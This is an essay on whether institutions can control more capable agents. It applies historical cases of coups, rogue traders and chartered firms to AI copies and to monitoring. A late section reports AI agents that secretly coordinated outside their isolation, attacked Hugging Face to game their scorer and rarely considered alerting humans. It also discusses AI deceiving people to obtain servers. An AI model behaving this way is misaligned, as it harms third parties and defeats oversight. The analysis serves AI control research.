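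Soldiers who take power have to fear other soldiers. Military regimes account for 5.6% of the country-years in *Coups and Regimes* but more than 22% of the coups. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba's troops arrested the president in January 2022, and army officers dismissed Damiba that September. Civilians inside the state fare badly when they try to take power without soldiers on their side. VOA gives the example of Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose attempt failed in 1962 because he couldn't win the army's support.

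Armstrong's argument implies that coups should be rarer where institutions are strong. Africa in Fact's *Why Coups Persist in Africa* compared coup attempts in African countries with a measure of how effective and honest their governments are. The correlation was −0.36, so better-governed countries tended to have fewer attempts. The correlation with successful coups was only −0.22, which could easily be chance. The article suggests that good government discourages attempts, while their success depends more on a country's wealth. That may be so, but the two correlations are too close to be strong evidence for it. Coups also damage governments, so bad government is probably partly a result of coups.

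### One trader in Singapore

Nick Leeson, a trader in his twenties at the Singapore office of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, lost money betting on Japanese shares and bonds and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. The bank believed that he was making safe profits from small price differences between exchanges. He could hide the losses because he ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, two jobs that banks normally give to different people.

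By the end of 1994 the hidden losses had reached £208 million. Leeson then bet heavily on the Japanese stock market. It fell after an earthquake hit Kobe in January 1995, and he bet even more to win the money back. When Barings discovered the account in late February, the losses came to £827 million, more than the bank could cover. Barings collapsed, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1. A court in Singapore sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison.

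Nick Leeson ruined Barings without ever controlling it. He couldn't appoint a director or set the bank's strategy, and his managers in London could have stopped his trading at any time. They kept sending him money because they thought he was one of their best traders. So an agent can escape its principal's control, and even destroy the principal, without taking control of it.

Leeson wasn't more capable than Barings, or even a good trader. He could lose so much only because the bank was rich and other firms trusted its name. An institution's resources count towards its capability when we compare it with an expert, but the expert controls some of those resources and can use them to do damage he could never do alone.

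### How experts win, and how often

Hanson's list includes two things that helped these experts, coordination and private information. Soldiers win if they can coordinate, and both Leeson and the general in the model benefited from knowing something that the principal didn't. Force isn't on the list, probably because economists assume that the courts have more of it than any agent. Leeson had only secrecy, which let him do great harm but not take over. Dia failed because he held high office but had no soldiers.

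The more people who plot together, the harder it is to keep the plot secret. If each conspirator independently has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, a plot of ten people is exposed 18% of the time and one of a hundred is exposed 87% of the time. This protects rulers from large groups of human experts, but it might not protect anyone from many copies of one AI model.

Some experts have had the means to take control and never tried. The armed forces of the United States hold overwhelming force, have a single chain of command and know far more than the president about most military threats, yet they have never attempted a coup. Lists of coups leave them out, along with the many other armies that could have removed their governments but didn't. The lists alone therefore can't establish how likely a strong and well-informed body of experts is to turn on its principal. They also can't establish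 whether the loyal armies held back because they expected to lose or, as LeCun would say, because they didn't want to rule.

The lists also leave out experts who get their way without openly taking power. A general who gets every budget he asks for because the president is afraid of him does not appear in Powell and Thyne's data.

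## If institutions are the more capable party, who controls them?

LeCun has a strong answer to critics who say a ministry can control a physicist because it is more capable than she is. If they are right, then voters who throw out the minister and judges who strike down his orders are controlling something more capable than themselves, and so are shareholders who replace the board of a giant firm. In a democracy, an army that has never attempted a coup also takes orders from a government that leaves office when it loses an election. LeCun can use these cases as examples of the less capable controlling the more capable, even if he has to give up the example of the minister and the physicist.

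They can't easily avoid this problem by saying that ministries aren't so capable. If the ministry is less capable than the physicist, then a less capable party controls an expert, as LeCun said.

### Grace's argument about corporations

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a related argument about firms. An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of something about as bad. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, took the standard argument that superhuman AI poses such a risk and rewrote it with corporations in place of AI systems:

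1. Any given corporation probably pursues goals, because pursuing goals pays.
2. If it fully achieved those goals, the result would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to spell out everything people care about, and most goals give whoever holds them a reason to control everything. A goal like maximising revenue can seem useful for years, until the corporation has enough influence to pursue it at society's expense. Even people who had found a good goal would have no reliable way of giving it to a corporation.
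3. Corporations are far more intelligent than individual people, so they will take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

Grace admits that a couple of details in the argument about AI, such as those about machine learning, don't apply to corporations. She also accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but hardly anyone expects those problems to end humanity. The reason might be that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. If so, Grace says, the argument should mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

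If an argument proves too much, one of its premises is false or missing, though its conclusion about AI could still be true. Grace herself considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. Her comparison also depends on defining superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Boeing meets that standard in designing airliners, but no firm is more capable than the rest of the world combined.

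Two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace relied on this difference. They expect developers to keep building more capable AI systems until some could overpower humanity, and they see no clear way for a corporation to become that powerful. A corporation employs relatively few people, who only partly share the same goals and find it hard to coordinate. Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in every 4,000 people worldwide.

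This reply supplies the premise that Grace asked for, but it also makes firms a much less useful example for LeCun. Walmart is more capable than a single shopper, who doesn't control it. The rest of humanity can control Walmart through governments and courts, but is not less capable than Walmart. Anyone who says that people control firms more capable than themselves is therefore switching from an individual when comparing capability to humanity as a whole when discussing control, and the same kind of switch made the staff example so persuasive.

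A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Grace had picked the wrong institutions, because the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, and the US and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any firm. Governments also have a much worse record than firms. They have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have brought disaster on huge numbers of people. For example, tens of millions starved in China between 1959 and 1961, largely because of government policies.

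The same writer suggested that firms may look safe partly because governments don't let them have nuclear weapons or grow into rivals. If people on another planet had never formed a group larger than a family and asked whether they should, it would be a mistake to tell them only about our corporations and leave out our governments. But no government has ruled the whole world, and none seems to last forever, so the writer wasn't sure whether the record of governments strengthens or weakens the case for AI risk.

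### Who restrains a firm?

Shareholders can vote out a firm's board, but most of them have little reason to monitor it. Suppose 100,000 people hold equal shares in a firm whose chief executive wastes $50 million. Each of them loses $500. If it costs $20,000 to find out what he is doing, nobody will bother, even though their combined loss is 2,500 times the cost of finding out. A pension fund that owns 5% of the firm loses $2.5 million, so it might well investigate.

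In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, got three of its candidates onto the oil company's board against the management's wishes. The small fund prevailed over a much larger company because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage trillions of dollars, voted for some of its candidates.

Standard Oil is a similar case. The company once refined about 90% of America's oil. The journalist Ida Tarbell exposed its methods in a series of magazine articles between 1902 and 1904, but she could not stop them herself. Her work helped prompt the federal government to sue in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that broke the company into 34 parts.

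Customers can restrain firms too. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that companies are more competent than people but don't overpower them, and that people could handle AI similarly by keeping track of which systems are trustworthy and making them compete for users. Individuals can use competition this way, for example by changing supermarkets, but only while there is another supermarket, which is itself an institution of about the same strength. Many of Standard Oil's customers, for instance, had nowhere else to buy lamp oil.

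People can also be content with firms they don't control. A commenter on the two researchers' reply said clever marketing sometimes gets him to buy a dud, but that he is still much better off than he would have been in the Stone Age, when people were more directly in control. He's probably right, but a person can benefit from a firm without being able to correct or stop it, and LeCun needs examples of control.

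Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that the law has dealt for centuries with harm from corporations and governments, which he calls "entities with superhuman capabilities", and he describes the law's record as mixed. One difficulty is that corporations help shape the laws that bind them, and Kolt worries that AI systems with legal rights could do the same.

### Bengal under the East India Company

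In 1757 the East India Company, a London trading firm with its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. By 1765 it had the right to collect the province's taxes, and within a few years it had raised land revenue by about 30%. The rains failed in 1769, and Bengal starved. The Company's council bought rice for its soldiers and did little to feed anyone else. It also decided to raise taxes by 10% to meet its revenue target, while some of its officials and their agents cornered local grain supplies. Estimates of deaths range from about 1 million to 10 million.

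The people of Bengal couldn't vote out the directors or pay their taxes to a competitor, and they had no court that could stop the Company. The shareholders could have pressured the directors, but they were doing well. In 1771, just after the famine, the Company paid them a dividend of 12.5%.

Parliament did step in, mainly because the Company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 gave the British government some say in how the Company ran Bengal, and a 1784 act put the Company under a government board. But many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company, and in 1773 Parliament also passed the Tea Act, which helped it sell its surplus tea in America. This is the kind of influence on lawmakers that Kolt describes. Edmund Burke, one of the Company's fiercest critics in Parliament, led the prosecution of its former governor-general, Warren Hastings,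 but the House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) describes the state's power to dissolve a corporation as an existing off-switch. The British state had this power throughout the Company's rule, but it took over the government of India only in 1858, after a vast rebellion, and dissolved the Company in 1874, more than a century after the famine. An off-switch protects people only if whoever holds it wants to use it, and nobody in Bengal had any say in whether Britain did.

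In both cases the institution that restrained the firm was at least as strong as the firm. Americans could vote for the government that broke up Standard Oil, but Bengalis had no vote in Britain and still couldn't remove their rulers when the British state replaced the East India Company in 1858. AI Impacts cites the eventual independence of most colonised countries as evidence that a stronger party needn't wipe out a weaker one. But Bengal's independence from Britain came 190 years after Plassey, and only once Indians had built powerful organisations of their own and the Second World War had exhausted Britain.

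### Who restrains a government?

Governments are a harder test, because citizens often have no stronger institution to turn to. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations about the Watergate scandal. The court had nine judges and no army, and Nixon headed an executive branch with millions of staff, including the armed forces. He obeyed the order and resigned 16 days after the ruling.

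Congress was about to impeach him, so he also faced an institution closer to him in power. The court has done much worse without such help. In 1832 it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and soldiers drove the Cherokee out in 1838.

When a court gets its way against a government, a less capable party is controlling a more capable one. The court relies, much as the minister does with the physicist, on other people accepting its authority, including people who work for the government it is restraining.

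Crowds with no official position can sometimes control a government. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, where thousands of police and soldiers stood ready. The officials in charge let the march go ahead, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. That June, protesters in Beijing had faced the Chinese army, which killed hundreds and perhaps thousands. Neither crowd could have beaten an army, but the marchers in Leipzig succeeded, partly because the Soviet Union wouldn't send its troops and partly because the people on the government's side held back.

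These cases are better evidence for LeCun than Standard Oil is, because the controlling party was the weaker one. But in all of them, its control depended on people inside the stronger party, such as officials who carry out a court's order or soldiers who refuse to shoot at a crowd.

### How a single AI would differ from a firm

Yudkowsky's Arbital article compares firms with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He first argues that firms consist of people, and that even tobacco companies employ humans who might refuse to go along with a plan to turn them into paperclips.

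Because firms consist of people, outsiders can also pressure those people individually. Yudkowsky imagines a firm that murders a rival's chief executive. The firm might gain a lot, but the managers who arranged it would risk prison for only some of the benefit, so they have good reason not to try. Simon Chesterman similarly notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to its human agents and shareholders, and that courts can look behind the corporation when someone uses it for fraud. He fears that if AI systems became legal persons, the engineers who built them would disclaim control.

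Governments have also benefited from the judgment of people inside them. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. He was right, and if he had reported an attack, it might have led to nuclear war.

The other differences on Yudkowsky's list concern speed, rivals and growth. A firm can't think faster than its employees, which gives governments and competitors time to react. It also has to deal with governments, trading partners and other firms as large as itself, all run by humans who think as fast as its own staff and are at least as intelligent. It can grow only by hiring more people, who have to communicate in words and have their own aims. Firms can't redesign their employees' brains, and they do little to improve how they reason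 as organisations. Yudkowsky notes that hardly any use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on how projects will turn out, and suspects that the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

Yudkowsky argues that a single AI could escape all these limits. It might think much faster than people, solve problems that need one very large mind, improve its own workings and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. If it improved quickly enough, a two-month lead over the next project could become decisive, leaving it without equals. He therefore objects to people who cite firms as evidence that superintelligence would be harmless. He also objects to those who say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

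One difference on his list is that the paperclip maximiser actually wants to kill everyone who might oppose it. LeCun would reject this assumption about its goals. The other differences concern what an AI could do, so they matter even to someone who has no idea what it would want.

### Which differences matter most?

Speed alone wouldn't make these cases irrelevant to AI. The lawsuit against Standard Oil took nearly five years to reach a Supreme Court decision. An AI that acted 100 times as fast as a firm could do nearly 500 years' worth of business in that time. No court could keep up with it unaided, but a court with equally fast AI systems might. Similarly, if an AI could copy and improve itself, rivals that could do so just as well might stay level with it.

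Standard Oil and the East India Company each faced an institution strong enough to restrain it. If an AI got so far ahead that it had no equals, we could learn little from these cases about whether anyone could restrain it. If it still had equals, the cases would be encouraging, but they wouldn't give LeCun the counterexample he needs. One strong party restraining another is compatible with Hinton's claim that less intelligent things don't control more intelligent ones.

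The court that restrained Nixon and the crowd in Leipzig are the kind of examples LeCun needs, but one difference could undermine them as evidence about AI. Both succeeded because people on the government's side complied or held back. A single AI has no clerks or soldiers inside it who could do the same, and governments may lose theirs too if AI systems take over those jobs. This difference could matter even if the AI were no faster than people and had plenty of rivals.

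An AI might still depend on people to run power stations and repair computers, and those people could refuse to help. Yudkowsky thinks that a strongly superhuman AI could soon stop needing them, for example by working out how proteins fold and then designing organisms to do its work. That is speculation, and even a brilliant design takes time to build and test. Until an AI can do without human help, people who refuse to work for it could have some of the power that soldiers had in Leipzig, if they know what they are refusing and can act together.

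Some legal scholars want to make AI systems more dependent on human institutions. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel and colleagues propose placing AIs inside corporations they call A-corps. An AI pursuing almost any goal will seek resources, which people usually treat as a reason to fear it. Arbel and colleagues argue that this also gives people leverage, because an AI that needs its A-corp's resources has a reason to avoid court penalties against the A-corp.

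Dissolving an A-corp could stop an AI that needs a bank account and enforceable contracts. When a state dissolves an ordinary firm, the staff go home because they no longer expect wages, and the bank freezes the account because the law requires it. But the AI in a dissolved A-corp could keep running until somebody switched off its computers. Alexander and Simon's off-switch for corporations would therefore stop an AI only if it needed the corporation to operate, or if people could still reach its computers.

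## What belongs on the AI side of the comparison?

An AI model can run on thousands of computers at once, so switching it off may involve more than dismissing a physicist does. Each running instance is called a copy. If a ministry replaced its physicist with an AI, it might need to control only the copy that does her job. Or it might need to control every copy of that model, including those used by banks and other ministries, or even every AI system in use anywhere.

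LeCun's picture of a boss with a staff of intelligent machines best fits a single copy of an AI, while people who warn that AI could take over usually have many copies in mind. So the two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether "the AI" is more capable than a ministry.

For questions about control, it makes sense to count on the AI side whichever copies would act together in a dispute with people. Likewise, the physicist's forty colleagues belong on the ministry's side only as long as they would support it against her.

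### From one copy to every system

A single copy of an AI is in a weaker position than the physicist, because the ministry can stop it and, within seconds, start another with exactly the same skills. Even if the copy is better at physics than any human, the ministry can probably do far more overall, especially if it has other copies working for it. The institution objection applies to a single copy much as it does to a human expert.

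Counting all the copies of a model changes the comparison, partly because the copies may all make the same choice. Suppose each of forty human physicists has an independent 1% chance of turning against the ministry. There is a 33% chance that at least one does, but he will almost certainly have loyal colleagues who might report him. If forty copies had the same 1% chance but always made the same choice, there would be a 1% chance that all of them turned at once, leaving nobody to report them. The average number of traitors is 0.4 in both cases.

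Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they have different instructions and have read different documents. But they share their training, so they also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a majority vote among them less reliable. And if a ministry replaces a copy that behaved badly with another copy of the same model, the replacement has the same tendencies.

Counting every AI system in use would add models from rival companies, trained differently but on much of the same text. Together these systems would be far more capable than any ministry. They are also the least likely to act as one party, since they include the systems that the ministry uses to watch the others. They all belong on the AI side only if they would act together, just as the physicist's colleagues belong on her side only if they would join her.

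### How many copies, and how fast?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many copies the developer of the first human-level AI could run. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he pointed out that training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. A developer that can afford the training can therefore afford a great many copies. With the same amount of computing, the number it could run for a year is

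(operations used in training) / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated how much computing human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the answer is

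10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

or about 300 million copies. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. It may even understate how much work they could do, because a copy doesn't sleep. It can run for 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 300 million copies could put in the hours of about 1.3 billion people.

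The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are much less certain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times the report's forecast of what would be available in 2036, the year he assumed. If each copy needed 10^15 operations per second and nothing else changed, there would be only about 30 million copies. He noted, however, that the report's central assumptions together would give more copies than his, but at a later date.

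Figures for recent models are much lower. By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. Companies seldom publish how much computing power a copy needs, but a model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to produce each word fragment, and produces 50 fragments a second, needs about 10^13 operations per second. These figures give about 1.6 million copies. That is 200 times fewer than Karnofsky's estimate, and the models of 2025 couldn't do everything a remote worker can, but 1.6 million is still about three-quarters of Walmart's workforce.

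Karnofsky has since considered much larger numbers of AIs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he discussed a world with enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of human-level AIs, which would outnumber people.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines fewer copies with far more ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine advising a major state on how to respond to a "country of geniuses" that appears in about 2027. Its 50 million people are each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that Amodei thinks such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century. Amodei expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at the same pace, though he concedes,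 in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that this is not certain.

If Amodei's image is right, the staff example is a poor guide, because governments and firms would be trying to control something more like another state than a physicist. The institution objection would then offer no reassurance, since both sides would have an institution. But fifty million geniuses with no government, laws or shared plans would be much less capable than the word "country" suggests, and Amodei says their motives could be anything from completely obedient to strange and alien.

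He also says that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people. Developers can partly trade numbers for speed, so hardware that runs 300 million copies at human speed could instead run roughly 3 million at 100 times that speed. This makes no difference for a parallel task, such as checking invoices, but it greatly speeds up a sequential one. A chain of reasoning that takes a person a year would take one of the fast copies less than four days.

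No ministry can speed up its staff's thinking like that, so fast AI copies might not share human institutions' weakness at tasks such as Go. They would still have to wait for things that faster thinking can't hurry, such as an experiment or the construction of a reactor.

### Are many copies more capable than one?

Researchers have compared teams of AI agents with single agents to test whether AI systems gain from working together, as the members of an institution often do. In this research, an "agent" is an AI model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools such as a web browser.

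Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total number of steps. They also tried four ways to organise a team: the members could work separately, report to a coordinator, discuss the problem among themselves, or combine a coordinator with discussion. These are the changes in the average success rate, compared with a single agent, on five of the six kinds of task:

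| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Results on the sixth, which involved typing commands into a computer, were mixed.

The financial work was mostly parallel, since several agents could research a merger at once while a single agent had to go through the sources one by one. Planning in Minecraft was sequential. To build a kind of stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved six blocks into place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. Yudkowsky's contrast between designing an airliner and playing Go seems to hold for copies of an AI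 too.

Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the 45% threshold is rough. The AI models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may work together better.

Later work is less favourable to teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested questions that require several facts in a chain, and gave teams and single agents the same number of tokens (word fragments) for thinking. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39% correctly on average and the best team design 38%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the best teams answered 37% correctly and single agents 29%.

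Tran and Kiela explain why they expected single agents to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a team write after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An official who summarises a file for a colleague may leave something out, but the summary can't reveal more about the answer than the file did. So a single agent that made perfect use of the file would do at least as well as a team passing summaries. Real models sometimes lose track of long or confusing files, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those cases.

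*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found that many had compared a team with one quick answer from one agent. When the single agent could answer several times and take a vote, or had a similar budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In one of the nine studies, single runs were right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents before any discussion raised that to 74.7%, but debate lowered the same five agents' accuracy to 71.5%.

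The gain from voting shows that copies don't all make the same mistakes, even with the same training and the same question. But agents that all have the same information can't add to it by talking. A ministry's physicists have worked on different machines and read different papers, so they often have something to tell each other. Copies could have this advantage too if each had seen different evidence, though that may not be enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent only part of the evidence, the agents' debates produced answers worse than random guesses.

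Teams of AI agents may also stop benefiting from added members well before they reach the size of a ministry. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams to networks of computers, which also lose time sending messages, reconciling conflicting versions and waiting for slow members.

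However, most of these studies compare ways to use a fixed amount of computing, while the worry about 300 million copies is what they could do with 300 million times the computing that one copy uses. Extra computing doesn't automatically help a team. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times as much computing as a single agent only tied with it, and both succeeded 73.9% of the time. But one copy couldn't research a thousand mergers in an afternoon, while a thousand copies could do so without needing to talk to each other.

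### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents organised itself, whereas researchers decide how the teams in their experiments are organised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

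OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer security skills and intended to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

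The agents behaved a lot like an institution. One of them became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. They specialised, named owners for shared projects, and developed rules for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan. Within five days some were signing their messages cryptographically, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time.

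The agents did not form a very well-run institution. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Others complained that somebody had overwritten shared work. The agents also made a large mistake together. They believed the scorer would check the record of what they had done and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by handing in answers they already had.

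A human plot with 700 members would almost certainly have leaked. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. So copies of different models can also cooperate, at least when the same company made both.

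The incident doesn't show how often copies would join such a scheme. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack took part. But most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started never used the board, and many of those that did were already looking for ways to cheat. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and might have been too charitable to the agents.

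### Copies that check copies

LeCun's side can reply that all this happened because nobody had given any of the copies the job of stopping it. A developer can set some copies to check others, much as a ministry employs auditors. Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination failures multiplied wasted work by 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately, but by only 4.4 in teams with a coordinator that checked their work. (The difference in final results was much smaller. Depending on the design, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.)

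Even in the Hugging Face incident, copies sometimes restrained each other. One agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third vetoed it as a way of manipulating people. Agents that considered alerting a human held back because they didn't think reporting was their task or saw no easy way to do it. A developer could easily fix both problems by giving agents a way to report and telling them to use it.

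But a second copy has the same training as the first, so it may be no more useful than a second expert who shares the first one's bias. A checker with the opposite aim should be easier to arrange with AI than with people, because a developer can instruct one copy to find faults in another's work. It's unclear how well these instructions would work if training had given both copies the same aim.

Copies with the same training don't necessarily share goals. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. If they are right, most of these agents cooperated at least partly because they faced the same obstacle, and a copy that books train tickets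 might have no reason to conspire with one that designs reactors. However, some agents gave up their own chances for the others, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky assumes that copies would cooperate against people so that he can ask who would win. He doesn't claim to have shown that they would. He considers the objection that AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would balance each other, and answers that this wouldn't help if the systems were willing to coordinate against people. That's true, but then the number of copies matters much less than whether they would coordinate. If Patel is right that automated firms will compete in the ordinary way, many copies would be working against each other.

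People also own the hardware that AI copies run on. A physicist who loses her job can still think, but a copy can think only while somebody's computers are running it. In the Hugging Face incident, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. The investigators think an outside process probably ended those runs. The next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

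Karnofsky thinks that human control of the hardware would hinder AI systems but isn't very reassuring. The systems might pay people to rent servers for them, deceive people into doing so, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. A model can also move in a way that a physicist can't, since anyone who obtains the file containing its parameters can run it on suitable computers elsewhere.

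Even if every copy stays on computers the ministry controls, the ministry may depend on them too much to switch them all off. Suppose it has replaced all forty physicists with copies of one model. It can stop any one copy and lose almost nothing. If it stops them all, it loses its expertise on the reactor, unless it has kept some human physicists or can quickly bring in a different model.

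## What belongs on the human side of the comparison?

If a ministry can no longer run its reactor without AI, other people may still be able to. The company that trained the model has engineers, and a ministry in another country may have kept its physicists. So whether people are more capable than an AI depends partly on which people we count.

In LeCun's example of a boss with a staff of machines, the human side is one person. People who raise the institution objection compare AI with a firm or a state, and people who fear extinction usually compare it with humanity as a whole.

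### One person, a firm and a state

One person is by far the weakest of these four candidates. A copy that writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second produces more than 2,000 words a minute, while most people read about 250. A manager who did nothing but read could get through about a ninth of one copy's output, or roughly a thousandth of the output of 100 copies. He could ask other copies for summaries, but then he would depend on those copies.

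The firm that runs the AI has many more readers, records of what each copy did, and access to the computers. But when the question is whether the firm can control the AI, the AI's own work shouldn't count towards the firm's capability, just as the physicist's talent shouldn't count towards the ministry's. Without its models, an AI company has a few thousand able people and a lot of unused hardware.

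A state can arrest people, seize computers and pass laws, but it usually knows less about a model than the company that trained it, much as American regulators knew less than Volkswagen about the software in its engines. Its power also mostly stops at its borders. If a company moves its work to a data centre abroad, the state has to persuade the host country to act, and that country may prefer to keep the business.

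### Why humanity is not an institution

Humanity can do more than any firm or state, because it includes all of them. But an institution has someone who can give orders, a budget to carry them out and some way to deal with anyone who refuses. The closest thing humanity has to this is the United Nations, whose regular budget of about $3.5 billion a year is less than New York City spends on its police. The UN borrows its soldiers from member states, and any of five countries can veto a binding Security Council decision.

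People have sometimes acted together anyway. Countries on both sides of the Cold War cooperated to wipe out smallpox and had succeeded by 1980. But no country gained anything by keeping smallpox, whereas a country that keeps running a powerful AI after everyone else has stopped may gain a great deal.

On the AI side, it made sense to count only the copies that would act together in a dispute. If we apply the same rule to people, many may not belong on the human side. An AI's owners might support it because it earns them money, customers because they rely on it, and workers because it pays them.

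Having many separate controllers can also make humanity worse at control than a typical firm. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping their AI under control. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each developer's chance is 99%, the chance that all ten succeed rises to about 90%. This matters if a single failure is enough to harm everyone. If the other nine developers could contain the tenth one's AI, having ten developers would be safer than having one.

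AI systems can pool their abilities too. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that non-human agents can also form groups and use technology, while groups of people remain limited by human abilities. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that superintelligent systems could form groups much larger and more effective than any human ones. He works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

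### People who use AI themselves

All four candidates can use AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use it. They say modern people are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology, although human biology has barely changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor are almost certainly right that someone who has an AI can do at least as well as the AI alone, because he can always do exactly what it recommends. But they accept that a person playing chess with a program's help can hardly do better than copy its moves. A player who does that has all of the program's capability but very little control, because he couldn't tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder that somebody had programmed in to make him lose.

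An AI's help belongs on the human side only if people could still rely on it in a dispute. A ministry that wants to stop a model from designing reactors can probably trust a simple program that measures radiation, but it has less reason to trust another copy of the same model.

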